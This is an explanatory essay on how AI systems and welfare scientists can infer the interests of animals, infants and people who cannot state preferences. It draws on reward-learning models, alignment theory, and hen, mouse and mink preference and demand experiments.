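# How AI Systems Can Infer the Interests of Animals, Infants and People Who Cannot State Them

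## Why can some beings' interests not be learned from feedback?

AI systems usually learn what people want from feedback, as people rate their answers, choose between them or correct them. These systems also affect some beings that cannot give such feedback, including animals, infants who cannot do so yet, and adults prevented by illness or disability. A *non-verbal being* is an animal, infant or other person who cannot state preferences in language, whether temporarily or permanently. People were trying to work out what is good for such beings before AI existed. Animal welfare scientists, developmental psychologists, doctors and courts each have their own methods, and machine learning has recently added more.

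The problem already exists in chicken houses. *A Narrative Review on Internet of Things and Artificial Intelligence* (Dhungana, Paneru and colleagues, 2026) describes controllers that read temperature, humidity and gas sensors and switch fans, heaters, misters and lights to hold set values without human input. On one farm in Brunei, fans or heaters started whenever temperature or air quality went outside set limits, and the system alerted the managers by text message or WhatsApp.

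*Climate-smart precision poultry farming* (Ngongolo and Abass, 2026) reviews 34 papers on automated climate control for meat chickens. The AI systems kept the temperature within half a degree of target, while older thermostats let it drift by two to four degrees. The birds spread out more evenly, showed fewer signs of stress, and gained 64 to 68 grams a day on 1.42 to 1.50 kilograms of feed per kilogram of growth. People chose all these measures. Some are related to how the birds fare, since an overheated flock grows badly, but a farmer would want fast growth on little feed however the birds felt. In *Economics of Commercial Layer House Ventilation*, a guide for keepers of laying hens, Donald writes that the operator should provide the best conditions for health, low stress and egg production "as far as is economically possible". The operator decides how far that is, and the hens have no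 way to rate the decision.

### What goes wrong when someone else gives the feedback

When an AI system learns from feedback, it first acts or offers a few possible outputs. A person responds with a rating, a choice between two outputs, a correction or a press of the stop button. A program then searches for a *reward function* that would make those responses likely. This function assigns a number to each situation or action to represent how much it is worth to that person. The system shifts its behaviour towards whatever the function scores highly, and the person responds again.

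*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gave these responses a common form by treating each one as a choice from a set of options. A comparison is a choice between two courses of action. A push on a robot's arm is a choice of the altered path over the other paths the person could have pushed it onto. In the notation of *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), slightly simplified, the probability of a choice *c* is

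$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta \, r(c))$$

where *r(c)* is the reward of what the choice leads to and *β* measures how reliably the chooser picks the better option. Suppose one of two options is worth one unit more than the other. A chooser with *β* = 0 picks it half the time, one with *β* = 1 about 73% of the time, and one with *β* = 3 about 95% of the time. The program works backwards from the choices to the *r* that best explains them.

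The same steps can be carried out when a farmer makes the choices and hens live with the results. The farmer compares two ventilation schedules, the program fits *r* to the farmer's choices, and the controller improves as measured by *r*. But *r* now describes what the farmer values, and it reflects the hens' interests only as far as the farmer knows and cares about them. More data will not fix this. The term *β* allows for careless mistakes, which average out over many choices, but a consistent preference for cheap heating does not average out, and the program will treat it as part of the goal. The process also loses its means of correction, because hens can't rate the results the way a user can mark down a bad answer for use in the next round of training.

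Hens do respond to their conditions. They crowd together when cold and call when distressed, and Ngongolo and Abass describe systems in which distress calls or coughing override the climate settings. Dhungana and colleagues report that programs can sort chicken calls with about 95% accuracy. These signals are far better than no information, but the bird's state still has to be inferred from them. Someone had to decide which recordings counted as distress before a program could learn to recognise them, and the accuracy figure measures agreement with that decision. The *ground truth*, meaning the correct answer needed to check the inference, is the bird's own state, and nobody has a record of it.

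When a being cannot give feedback, the harm this does depends a good deal on who represents it. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) discusses AI systems that base their ethics on society's combined views, and suggests that leaving out children may matter little if their parents are included, because parents invest so heavily in their children's success. A farmer knows some of what a parent would know about those in their care, but also makes money from the hens' eggs, and this can conflict with the hens' interests.

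### Preference, interest and welfare

A *preference* is a being's ranking of one option over another, shown by what it chooses or says. An *interest* is what is good for a being, whether or not the being would choose it. *Welfare* is how well a being's life is going for it, including its health and feelings.

A baby being vaccinated pulls her arm away and screams, which shows a preference about as clearly as behaviour can. Yet the injection is in her interest. It lowers her welfare for an afternoon but probably raises it over the following years. A system that learned only from her reactions would learn to keep the needle away, and so would one that tracked her welfare hour by hour. An adult who flinched in the same way could explain that she still wanted the injection.

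### What an AI system could align with

*AI alignment* is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want or value. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible aims. A system could follow a person's instructions, or do what the person intends. It could act on revealed preferences, which are those the person's behaviour shows, or on informed preferences, which are those the person would have if rational and informed. It could serve the person's interests, understood as what is objectively best for them. Or it could follow values, and do what it morally ought to do as an individual or a society defines that. Gabriel discussed these aims mainly for one person directing one machine, and fewer of them apply when the one affected cannot speak.

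Instructions are the first source of information to rule out. Researchers already distrust them because a machine may follow them too literally, as when King Midas got exactly the golden touch he asked for. The usual remedy is to work out what the person meant, but a hen gives no instructions to interpret. Soenke Ziesche (2021), in *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals*, applied part of Gabriel's list to animals and concluded that learning from expressed intentions would require animals to report on themselves, which is hard unless AI systems find ways to communicate with them.

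Animals and infants plainly choose things, so an AI system can still try to learn their revealed preferences. Ziesche links these preferences to the behavioural side of animal welfare science: movements, facial expressions, what an animal works for and what it avoids. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, also targets revealed preferences. But Gabriel raises several objections to relying on them, even for adults who can talk. Many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. Choices in ordinary life are weak evidence of what someone would want in an emergency. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction, and people who have known only deprivation may come to want very little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports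 an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment. All of these objections also apply to non-verbal beings, and they are more serious there because nobody can ask these beings whether a choice was a mistake.

Informed preferences are what a being would want if it knew more and reasoned better. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent system should do what humans would agree they wanted after much longer thought in better conditions. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, would extend this to every sentient being, meaning every being that can have good or bad experiences. The system would model each mind, improve the model's knowledge and reasoning, and see what it then wanted. Moret grants that nobody has any idea what a squirrel's informed preferences would be, but replies that humans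 cannot work out their own either. That reply is fair as far as it goes, but a person can read a proposed account of her informed preferences and reject it, which a squirrel cannot do. The squirrel's inability to object matters because a version of it that understood enough to hold views about forestry may have little in common with the real animal.

Interests are still available as a target, and they seem the natural one for beings who cannot speak. Ziesche links them to bodily measures such as stress hormones and vital signs, and ideally to brain processes that track wellbeing. Animal scientists also have checklists, and one that Ziesche cites covers hunger and thirst, environmental challenge, disease and injury, restriction of behaviour, and fear, pain or distress. Such a list is hard to validate because animals cannot say whether they agree with it. For people, Gabriel points out, the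 evidence includes their own beliefs about what makes their lives go well, and lists of basic human capabilities have won some agreement across cultures.

A society's values are always available to guide an AI system, because they don't require any input from the being concerned. A society can decide that its machines must not cause hens needless pain, or that hens are there to lay eggs cheaply.

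### The argument over including animals

For years, work on AI ethics hardly discussed animals. In *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, Peter Singer and Tse Yip Fai (2023) found no discussion of animals in 77 courses on AI or computer ethics. They found some in 7 of more than 200 papers and books, and in one of 72 statements of AI principles, the Serbian government's.

One defence of this silence is that human preferences already include some concern for animals. As Moret reports, the computer scientist Stuart Russell holds this view and adds that it would be hard to justify building a machine that cared about animals more than humans do. Moret replies that few people would accept a system that learned only from men, or only from the chief executive of the company that built it, on the assurance that those people would care about everyone else once they had thought it over. Moret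 adds that, given the record of factory farming, there is less reason to trust people to care about animals than about other people. This seems right about the risk, but it does not fully answer Russell's worry, which is about who has the authority to set a machine's goals as well as who might suffer from them.

A more modest argument avoids much of this dispute. *AI Alignment: The Case for Including Animals* (Singer, Tse, Ziesche and Moret, 2025) argues that because people should prevent harm to animals when they can do so without significant sacrifice, there are strong moral reasons to give AI systems at least a basic level of concern for animal welfare. One can accept this argument without deciding how to weigh a hen's interests against a human's.

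Ziesche's 2021 proposal for how a machine could find out what those interests are has three steps, which are to extract the values of all the beings concerned, combine them, and build the result into a system. For the first step, Ziesche would have AI systems look for patterns in raw data on animals from implanted chips, camera traps and satellites. Ziesche wants the data raw because people who want meat, eggs or land are poor judges of what animals need. This suspicion is reasonable, as the measures in the poultry papers suggest. But raw data is unlabelled. A system can discover that hens in one barn move less and call more, but deciding whether this is bad for them takes a further judgement. Baum argues that designers have to decide in advance whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and cannot leave these choices to the machine. Ziesche even quotes Baum's warning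 that designers do not know what it is like to be a cow or a frog.

Future technology could make the choice of target matter more. The forum post *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* lists some ways advanced AI might reduce suffering in meat production, including cell-cultured meat, animal bodies without brains, and conscious animals bred or engineered to enjoy life in a factory farm. Any test of revealed preference would show that a hen engineered this way likes her cage. Whether the cage is good for her depends on whether interests include anything beyond enjoyment and getting what one wants, which philosophers dispute.

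### Are preferences the right thing to look for?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong starting point for alignment, even for ordinary adults. They reject three assumptions they call preferentist: that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that rationality means maximising expected utility, and that an aligned system satisfies the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, that preferences shift with context, that some goods can't be compared on a single scale, and that utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable in the first place. They would instead align each system with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, negotiated by everyone with a stake.

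A standard for a good barn controller or nursing robot does not depend on the hen or the patient stating anything, but negotiating that standard does. The hen will be absent from the negotiation, so somebody must again speak for her. The claim that preferences rest on reasons may also fit her less well, since a hen who picks the warm corner has presumably not weighed any considerations. Her choice could be closer to basic evidence about her than a shopper's choice is about the shopper, though it remains an uncertain guide to what is good for her.

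### What evidence remains

If the affected being cannot answer, a system or a human decision-maker can use four other sources of evidence: what the being said in the past, what it does now, what it may say later, and what is known about others like it. The amount of each kind of evidence varies widely between groups. An important factor is *decision-making capacity*, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision.

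| Group | Past statements | Present behaviour | A future self who may comment | Data from similar individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | None | Plenty: choices, effort, calls, posture | None | Plenty, but the others cannot report either |
| Infants | None | Some: crying, gaze, facial expression | Usually, years later and without memory of the time | Other infants' behaviour; reports only from older children and adults |
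| Adults who once had capacity | Often: written directives, conversations, a lifetime of choices | Varies from rich (dementia) to none (coma) | Sometimes, after recovery | Good: comparable people can say what they would want |
| Adults who never had capacity | None on complex decisions | Some, often in signs that only close carers can read | Rarely | Thin: few comparable people can report |
| People who are conscious but cannot respond | Often | Little or none that an observer can see; brain signals may stand in | Possible, with recovery or a communication device | Some: people who came through the same condition |

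The groups in the table overlap. Someone with dementia may lack the capacity to decide about surgery but still say clearly which jumper she wants. A conscious patient who cannot move usually had the capacity to make decisions before the injury.

The feedback that is available is also flawed. A person who writes a directive about future care has not yet lived through the illness. A grown child can comment on how her parents treated her as an infant, but that treatment helped shape the person she became. Patients who recover can tell doctors whether the treatment was worth it, but their reports are biased because they exclude patients who died of it.

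The largest difference, which the last column does not show, is whether similar individuals can say what they would want. For a man in a coma, a program can learn from what people of his age and outlook say they would choose. Data from a thousand hens can show what hens generally pick, but no hen can report whether the choice was good for her. Doctors and courts can therefore often rely on what people say, and they have rules for the *surrogate*, the person who decides for someone who lacks capacity. Researchers who study animals have had to rely on behaviour, chiefly through *preference tests*, experiments that offer a being options and record which it takes.

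## What does an animal's choice between options show?

In 1964 Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* described hens crowded into battery cages without fresh air or sunlight. According to the poultry scientist Ian Duncan, the outcry in Britain led the government to appoint a committee on intensive farming under Professor Rogers Brambell. In its 1965 report, the committee especially criticized cage floors made of chicken wire, a thin netting with a hexagonal mesh, because it thought a hen's foot could not grip the wire well. It recommended a heavier rectangular mesh.

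Hughes and Black tested this advice on hens in 1973. *Preference and Motivation Testing* (Fraser and Matthews, 1997) describes their experiment as the first to use a preference test on a question of farm animal welfare. They kept hens in cages with two sections, each with a different floor, and recorded how long the birds spent on each. The hens did not strongly prefer or avoid any floor, but overall they tended to prefer the chicken wire.

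The hens' preference counts only slightly against the committee's guess about what hens find comfortable, because it was weak. It doesn't show which floor is better for a hen's feet after a year of standing on it, because the hens could respond only to what each floor was like when they chose.

### How a preference test works

The experimenter first picks the options and usually offers them two at a time, because options can affect each other. Mice, for example, drink more in total when there are more bottles. Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, ran such tests on 11 female mice, six male rhesus macaques and three groups of people. One of the mouse experiments used five liquids: almond milk, apple juice, water, a weak acid and bitter quinine. With *n* options there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five liquids make ten pairs.

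The next step is habituation, which means letting the animals get used to the options before the test. The experimenters offered each liquid on its own for 24 hours. They then put the two liquids of a pair in two corners of the test cage for 24 hours, and switched their positions for another 24 hours because some animals favour one side. A mouse that always drinks in the left corner will favour each liquid for one day, so its side preference cancels out over the two days. Each pair ended with a day of plain water, so ten pairs took about a month.

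The experimenter also has to decide what counts as a choice. Each mouse carried an identity chip, and a gate let one mouse at a time into a corner so that the others could not influence it. Sensors recorded every visit during which the mouse licked the spout. For each pair of liquids, the one that drew more of these visits counted as that mouse's choice. The macaques had two bottles for 15 minutes, and the experimenters measured how much they drank from each.

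Other studies use the time an animal spends with an option, or which option it approaches first. These measures can disagree. Time understates the importance of something an animal needs badly but only briefly, such as a hen's nest. The definition of a steady preference can also be a matter of judgement. In *Dichotomy in choice of nest characteristics by caged laying hens*, researchers swapped two nests with different floors and watched where each hen laid next, which showed whether she was choosing the floor or the place. They called her choice consistent if she had laid all five eggs before the swap in one site and at least seven of the ten after it in one site, and acknowledged that these cut-offs were arbitrary.

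### From pairs to a scale

Ten results can give an order, but an order does not show how far apart the options are. To estimate the distances, Pfefferle and colleagues used the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each option *i* a positive number *w*ᵢ, called its worth. The probability that *i* beats *j* is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}$$

A program finds the worths that best fit the recorded wins and losses, and scales them to add up to 1. Almond milk came out at 0.52 and apple juice at 0.30, so milk should beat juice about 63% of the time (0.52/(0.52 + 0.30)). Juice should beat water about 67% of the time, and water should beat quinine about 94%.

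The same mice also went through a second set of tests, with liquids that differed much less.

| Very different liquids | Worth | Similar liquids | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almond milk | 0.52 | Weaker sugar water | 0.31 |
| Apple juice | 0.30 | Stronger sugar water | 0.22 |
| Water | 0.15 | Water | 0.20 |
| Weak acid | 0.02 | Weak salt water | 0.18 |
| Quinine | 0.01 | Weak acid | 0.10 |

This formula is the same as the choice rule from reward learning if *w*ᵢ = exp(*βr*ᵢ), where *r*ᵢ is the reward of option *i* and *β* is the chooser's reliability. A scientist who ranks drinks for mice is therefore fitting the same model as a system that learns from people's comparisons.

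The 63% means that about seven mice in eleven should favour milk over juice, because each mouse contributed one win or loss per pair. It is not the share of sips that a mouse takes from the milk, or a measure of how much more it likes milk. If every mouse had made 51 visits to the milk for every 49 to the juice, milk would have won all eleven contests, and the model would have placed it very far above juice even though no mouse had a strong preference. With data coded this way, the distances depend heavily on how much the animals agree with each other. Pfefferle and colleagues nevertheless treat them as a good proxy for relative *valence*, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant the options are.

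A stricter threshold can guard against this. Pfefferle and colleagues repeated the analysis, counting a pair as a tie unless one liquid drew more than 65% of the visits. The order of the five very different liquids stayed the same.

They also proposed two measures of how far to trust a ranking. The *intransitivity ratio* is the share of triples of options in which an animal chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. The *consensus error* measures disagreement between animals. It is 0% if they all make the same choice and 100% if they split evenly between the two options.

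For the very different liquids, the mice made no circular choices and the consensus error was 16%. They disagreed mostly about milk, juice and water, and nearly every mouse ranked acid and quinine lowest. For the similar liquids, the consensus error was 85%, and the weaker sugar water even ranked above the stronger. The mice made circular choices in 31.8% of the triples, which is no better than chance. Three pairwise choices have eight possible outcomes, two of them circular, so choosing at random would produce circles 25% of the time. The 65% threshold raised the intransitivity ratio to 54.5% because it turned so many pairs into ties.

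The model still estimated a worth for each of the similar liquids, and someone who saw only those estimates might redesign a cage based on them.

Pfefferle and colleagues tested the method on people by comparing its results with separate ratings. They showed volunteers pairs of pictures and asked which one evoked more positive feelings. About a hundred other people had already rated each picture for pleasantness. When the pictures ranged from a lake to a boy holding a gun, the worths calculated from the volunteers' choices gave almost the same order as the ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.96. A second group two years later produced the same figure. For pictures closer together in pleasantness, the correlation was 0.86. This is good evidence that the arithmetic recovers an order, but a rank correlation does not test the distances between worths. The volunteers were also reporting their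 feelings, whereas the inference from what a mouse drinks to what it feels was not checked in this way.

### When a third option changes the choice

The Bradley–Terry model assumes an option's worth stays the same whatever else is available. In *Mechanisms of decision-making and the interpretation of choice tests*, Bateson (2004) questions this assumption with evidence from foraging animals. Gray jays chose between feeding stations that differed in the number of raisins and the length of the wire tunnel leading to them. Adding a third station increased the share of choices going to one of the original two. In some experiments with hummingbirds, adding a third artificial flower reversed the birds' preference between the first two.

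Bateson suggests that animals may compare options by rank, one feature at a time. Suppose station A has more raisins and station B has the shorter tunnel. Each ranks first on one feature and second on the other, so they tie. If station C is added, with an intermediate number of raisins and the longest tunnel, A still ranks first on raisins and second on tunnel length, but B drops to third on raisins. A now wins, although neither A nor B has changed.

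Preference tests should offer animals the options they will actually have. Captive mink valued a water pool far above toys when both were available. Bateson points out that toys might matter more without the pool, because they would be the only outlet for play left. A farmer who could not afford pools would be wrong to conclude from that experiment that toys were not worth buying.

### Results that depend on the apparatus

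A *T-maze* is a corridor that splits into two arms, with a different option at the end of each. In an earlier experiment that Pfefferle and colleagues describe, mice that were known to prefer almond milk to apple juice went into a T-maze with one liquid in each arm. They alternated between the arms and rarely drank anything. Rodents tend to explore the arm they have not just visited, and these mice were not thirsty enough to stop exploring. An experimenter who did not know their tastes could have concluded that they had no preference.

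The remedy is to test the apparatus on a preference that another method has already established. The later experiment also moved the choice into the mice's living quarters and gave them whole days to make it.

A clear preference in a choice test can reflect a feature of the apparatus other than the one being studied. Fraser and Matthews describe two experiments on how wide a stall sows want when they give birth. In one, the stalls stood side by side in a large room, with solid walls and open ends, and the sows tended to use the narrowest, perhaps because it hid them better. In the other, the stalls radiated from a central area and had closed ends, and the sows strongly preferred the widest. They had to back out of these stalls, which is easier in a wide one.

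Studies of hens have produced a similar conflict. *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage* (Dawkins, 1978) found that hens chose a small cage with a grass floor over a larger one with a wire floor, but *Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types* (Lagadic and Faure, 1987) found that hens gave litter a low priority compared with extra space. In the second study, the hens had to peck a key to make the cage bigger. Hens naturally peck for food but walk into new areas, so Fraser and Matthews doubt that pecking is a fair measure of how much a hen wants space. They recommend repeating an experiment with a different apparatus before believing the result. A single preference test, however careful, is therefore weak support for a rule about how to house millions of birds.

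Sometimes researchers ask too simple a question. When they tested whether pigs preferred straw or bare concrete, the results were very inconsistent. Later work explained the inconsistency by showing that pigs like straw for foraging but hardly care about it while they eat or drink. They also choose to lie on it in the cold and avoid it in the heat, and sows want it much more just before giving birth. An average over the whole day would miss most of these differences.

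### Choices that depend on experience

Dawkins (1977), in *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, first let hens move freely between a battery cage and a large pen, and found no preference. She thought the pen might have been too similar to the cage. Both were indoors, and they differed mainly in size and in the wood shavings on the pen's floor.

Dawkins then used a T-maze in which one turn led to five minutes in a battery cage and the other to five minutes in an outdoor run. The hens tended to choose the run, but their choices depended heavily on where they had lived before. Birds that had been living outside consistently and markedly preferred the run. Birds from cages tended to choose the cage at first, and came to prefer the run only after a few minutes in it had made it familiar. Testing the caged birds only once would have suggested that they preferred cages.

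Animals sometimes need more than a few minutes to get used to the options in a choice test. Fraser and Matthews report that sows given a choice of floors strongly preferred the familiar concrete to metal and plastic. The preference faded only after several weeks, perhaps because the sows needed that long to become confident walking and lying on the other surfaces.

The Brambell Committee had met the same difficulty without recognising it. One of its members, W. H. Thorpe, proposed "asking" animals which conditions they preferred, and gave the example of some African buffalo that had been kept in pens and then released in Nairobi National Park. At nightfall they came back and tried to get into the paddocks. Thorpe thought the buffalo could judge because they had experienced a range of conditions. But the park was new to them and smelled of lions, so their behaviour may have shown little more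 than a wish to be somewhere familiar.

Experimenters now try to give animals enough time with every option before counting any choices, so that the initial shock of something new doesn't affect the results. They still have to decide what prior experience the test animals should have. Bateson advises testing animals whose state and surroundings are as close as possible to those of the animals whose welfare is in question. For caged hens, that would mean testing hens that have known only cages, but familiarity distorts these hens' first choices the most. The choices of hens that know both cages and the alternative seem more informative about which is better, while the choices of cage-reared hens seem more informative about how caged hens would respond to a sudden move.

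### The lesser of two evils

The results so far show which of the available options an animal preferred, but not whether that option was good for it. In *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens*, Dawkins (1981) reports that hens entered cages so small that they could hardly turn round, because these cages had litter on the floor. This does not show that hens like tiny cages. If the experiment had used only tiny cages, some with litter and some with wire, the hens would still have clearly preferred the ones with litter, and a careless reader could have concluded that a tiny cage with litter is a good home for a hen.

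It is also possible to conclude wrongly that an animal is harmed when it doesn't get its first choice. An animal that gets its second choice may be content, just as a person who prefers grapes is not harmed by getting cherries. This mistake is easy to make with preference tests because each animal compares the options at nearly the same time and place. This removes most of the random variation, so even a very slight preference can be statistically significant.

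Researchers can learn more from an animal's choices by offering it better options. In Dawkins's experiments, hens showed no preference between a cage and a pen. The hens showed that they would rather be somewhere else only when Dawkins offered an outdoor run. But researchers can't offer every possible option, and a ranking alone can't show which options are bad and which are good. They therefore also measure how hard an animal will work to get an option or avoid it.

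### Choices that harm health

Many fish swim away from water that contains too much copper. They generally do not avoid phenol or selenium, even at levels that injure or kill them, presumably because they never evolved the ability to detect them. Rats quickly learn to avoid a poisoned food if it has a distinct flavour, but not if it differs only in colour or pellet size. Fraser and Matthews use these cases to show that an animal's choices protect it only from dangers it can sense and learn about.

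Duncan raised another problem in a 1978 critique of preference tests, writing that animals "cannot be expected to weigh up the long-term consequences of their decisions". His example was the *trap-nest*, a nest box that closes behind a hen and holds her until a handler lets her out, which may be hours after she has laid. She has no food, water or company in the meantime, yet hens keep going back to these nests. Duncan argued that a hen about to lay is responding to what she wants at that moment, so her return does not show that she is indifferent to being shut in or that the nest is worth it to her.

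Later evidence suggests that this is too sweeping, at least over short periods. Nicol (2023), in *The Gordon Memorial Lecture*, describes an experiment in which hens could peck one key for three seconds of food after a two-second delay, or another for 22 seconds of food after a six-second delay. They generally chose the longer delay. However, six seconds is much shorter than an afternoon in a trap-nest, and the hens had learned exactly what they would get for waiting.

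Fraser and Matthews suggest limiting preference tests to the kinds of choice that a species evolved to make and that the individual is used to making. This would rule out tests involving invisible pollutants or delayed illness, but allow most tests of flooring, temperature and company. Bateson notes that breeding may have weakened an animal's ability to choose well even in these cases. Bateson also reports an argument that as long as an animal's physical health is not severely compromised, giving it what it wants may still be best for its welfare. That argument would not satisfy anyone who thinks health matters for its own sake, but it suggests that people or sensors could screen out dangerous options and let the animal choose among the rest.

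### Averages that hide individuals

Suppose that half the hens in a barn always choose a high perch and half always choose a low one. Their choices average 50:50, as they would if no hen had a preference. But a barn with only one kind of perch would deny half the hens the perch they prefer.

Nicol and her colleagues found that hens differ in this way. They offered individual birds pairs of environments with different arrangements for foraging, perching and nesting. Different birds preferred different environments, but each tended to pick the same one in at least five of six trials, and often in all six. A bird choosing at random would pick the same environment at least five times out of six only about 22% of the time. The most consistent birds also chose fastest. Their choices were transitive more often than chance would produce, even when the tests were spread over a long period.

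A group's majority preferences can be inconsistent even when each animal's preferences are consistent. Suppose one hen ranks three pens A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three hens prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preference is circular.

This is why Pfefferle and colleagues calculate circular choices separately for each animal. A high consensus error with few circles suggests that each animal has stable preferences but that these differ between animals, so a designer should provide several options. A high consensus error with many circles, as with the mice and the similar liquids, suggests that the individuals had no stable order either. The choice may then hardly matter to the animals, or the test may have failed.

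### Do choices agree with other signs of welfare?

If a hen's choices track what is good for her, she should do better in the places she chooses. Nicol and colleagues tested this in a series of experiments. Hens in environments they preferred were calmer when people handled them or when they met something new. They also preened more, shook their heads less, had drier droppings and showed less physiological stress.

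The results for optimism were less clear. Tests of *judgement bias* examine whether an animal treats an ambiguous signal as a sign of something good or bad, on the theory that animals in a better state will be more optimistic. Nicol reports that some hens were consistently optimistic and others pessimistic, but this had no strong link to whether they were living where they preferred. Less-preferred environments did make each bird's outlook less stable.

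*Welfare-improving enrichments greatly reduce hens' startle responses* describes a similar split. The researchers kept some hens in small plain pens and others in large pens with platforms, sand and peat. To confirm that the second group preferred the richer pen, they attached a copy of the plain one and recorded where the birds went over 60 days, allowing for the difference in size. The hens in rich pens startled much less than the others, but the two groups hardly differed in judgement bias.

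These results could count against hens' choices or against the optimism test. Nicol leans towards the second reading, and regards a hen's preference as a gold standard for judging other indicators, since only the hen can tell us what matters to her. This is somewhat circular, because if agreement confirms the standard and disagreement discredits the indicator, no result can count against the choices. But the agreement is still some evidence that the choices are meaningful, because there is no obvious reason for meaningless choices to agree with preening, droppings and stress all at once.

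The other indicators also have limits. Jirkof, Rudeck and Lewejohann (2019), in *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare*, point out that a rodent in mild pain can have a normal weight, and that low levels of stress hormones do not show that an animal feels good. So if a hen is less stressed in the pen she prefers, that is better evidence that the pen spares her something bad than that she enjoys it.

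We don't know whether some animals feel anything, so their choices may not reveal feelings. People farm an estimated 440 billion shrimp, prawns and other decapod crustaceans a year. Campbell and Lee (2025), in *A review of behavioral testing in decapod shrimp (Caridea) and prawns (Dendrobranchiata)*, report that shrimp and prawns choose between shelters, temperatures and foods, and that two species of shrimp moved away from water with more copper in it. Researchers still disagree about whether these animals can suffer, and small species have had very little study. Shrimp might avoid copper because they find it unpleasant, but they could also avoid it without feeling anything.

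## How can the strength of an animal's wants be measured?

Suppose one hen will push open a heavy door to reach a nest box, and another will not walk round a corner for one. A preference test that lets each hen choose between a pen with a nest box and a pen without one will give the same result for both, although losing the nest box would probably matter far more to the first hen.

In the early 1980s Dawkins proposed using an idea from economics to measure how strongly animals want things. When prices rise, people keep buying bread or rice but cut back on luxuries. A *consumer demand test* uses effort in place of money. The experimenter makes a resource harder to get, for example by adding weight to a door or requiring more presses of a lever, and records how much of it the animal still obtains. In *From an animal's point of view*, Dawkins (1990) argued that how hard an animal will work to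 reach or escape a situation indicates how it feels about that situation. If an animal keeps working for something as the effort required increases, withholding it is very likely to cause suffering.

How much an animal will give up for something depends on what it already has. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* (Kahnau, Habedank and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Dawkins in which hens usually chose a cage with litter and no food over a wire-floored cage with food. Hens that had gone without food beforehand chose the wire cage. Dawkins's first demand tests found no evidence that hens treated litter as a necessity, though she considered the results preliminary.

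An animal may also badly want something it does not need to survive. Dawkins's example was a caged bird whose wild relatives migrate in autumn. The bird has plenty of food and would be safe staying where it is, but its urge to leave may be strong enough to make it suffer.

### Elasticity and other measures

The *elasticity* of demand is the proportional change in the amount an animal obtains divided by the proportional change in price. Researchers usually calculate it with logarithms:

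$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln(Q_2/Q_1)}{\ln(P_2/P_1)}$$

Here *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the amounts obtained before and after the change, and *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the prices. Suppose an experimenter doubles the weight on two doors, one leading to a nest and the other to a tunnel. Weekly visits fall from 100 to 90 for the nest and from 100 to 40 for the tunnel. The elasticity is ln(0.9)/ln(2) ≈ −0.15 for the nest and ln(0.4)/ln(2) ≈ −1.3 for the tunnel. Demand for the nest is *inelastic*, meaning that price hardly affects it.

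The animal in this example now does 80% more work for the nest, because it makes 90 visits and each takes twice as much work as before. It does 20% less work for the tunnel. At an elasticity of exactly −1, its total work for a resource would stay the same. Some researchers use that value to separate necessities from luxuries.

Real animals show such differences. In *Environmental requirements of pigs measured by behavioural demand functions*, the number of responses required for each reward rose in steps from one to 30. The pigs' demand was least elastic for food and most elastic for simply making a door open. Kahnau, Habedank and colleagues describe mice that visited two tunnel systems less often as access took more effort, but visited a running wheel just as often.

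A flat demand curve does not always mean a strong want, however. Kirkden, Edwards and Broom (2003) argue in *A theoretical comparison of the consumer surplus and the elasticities of demand* that elasticity tends to mix up how hard an animal will work to keep what it has with how soon it has had enough. For example, a hen that wants to visit a nest once a day will visit once a day until the door to it is heavier than she is willing to push. If the experiment uses only light doors, her demand will look perfectly inelastic, even if a slightly heavier door would have stopped her.

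Kirkden and colleagues prefer *consumer surplus*, which is calculated from the area under the demand curve. Suppose a mink would push up to 1,000 grams for its first visit of the day to a pool, 600 for a second and 200 for a third. If the door carries no weight, the mink makes all three visits and its consumer surplus is 1,800 grams. A simpler measure is the *maximum price paid*, also called the reservation price, which for this mink is 1,000 grams.

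### Mink and the water bath

*Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough, 2001) applied these measures to a public dispute over fur farming. Farms were producing about 30 million mink pelts a year from animals kept in wire cages roughly 90 centimetres long, each with one nest box. Wild mink patrol territories one to four kilometres long, and dive and swim after prey. Opponents said that the cages frustrated mink, while defenders replied that farmed mink were healthy and bred well.

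The researchers' manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, describes the experiment. Eight male and eight female farm-raised mink lived alone, each in an ordinary farm cage with food, water and a nest. One-way doors led from the cage to seven compartments:

- a pool about 1.5 metres long, filled with 20 centimetres of water
- a platform at the top of a two-metre vertical tunnel
- new objects every day, such as packaging or a traffic cone
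- a second nest site, made of hay in a wire box
- toys to chew and handle, such as tennis balls
- a plastic tunnel
- nothing, to show how much the mink wanted extra space

The doors carried no extra weight for the first seven days, and then the weight rose by 0.25 kilograms every seven days up to 1.25 kilograms, more than a typical female mink weighs. The pool came first on all four measures: the mink spent the most total effort on it, pushed the heaviest doors to reach it, got the largest consumer surplus from it, and had the least elastic demand for it.

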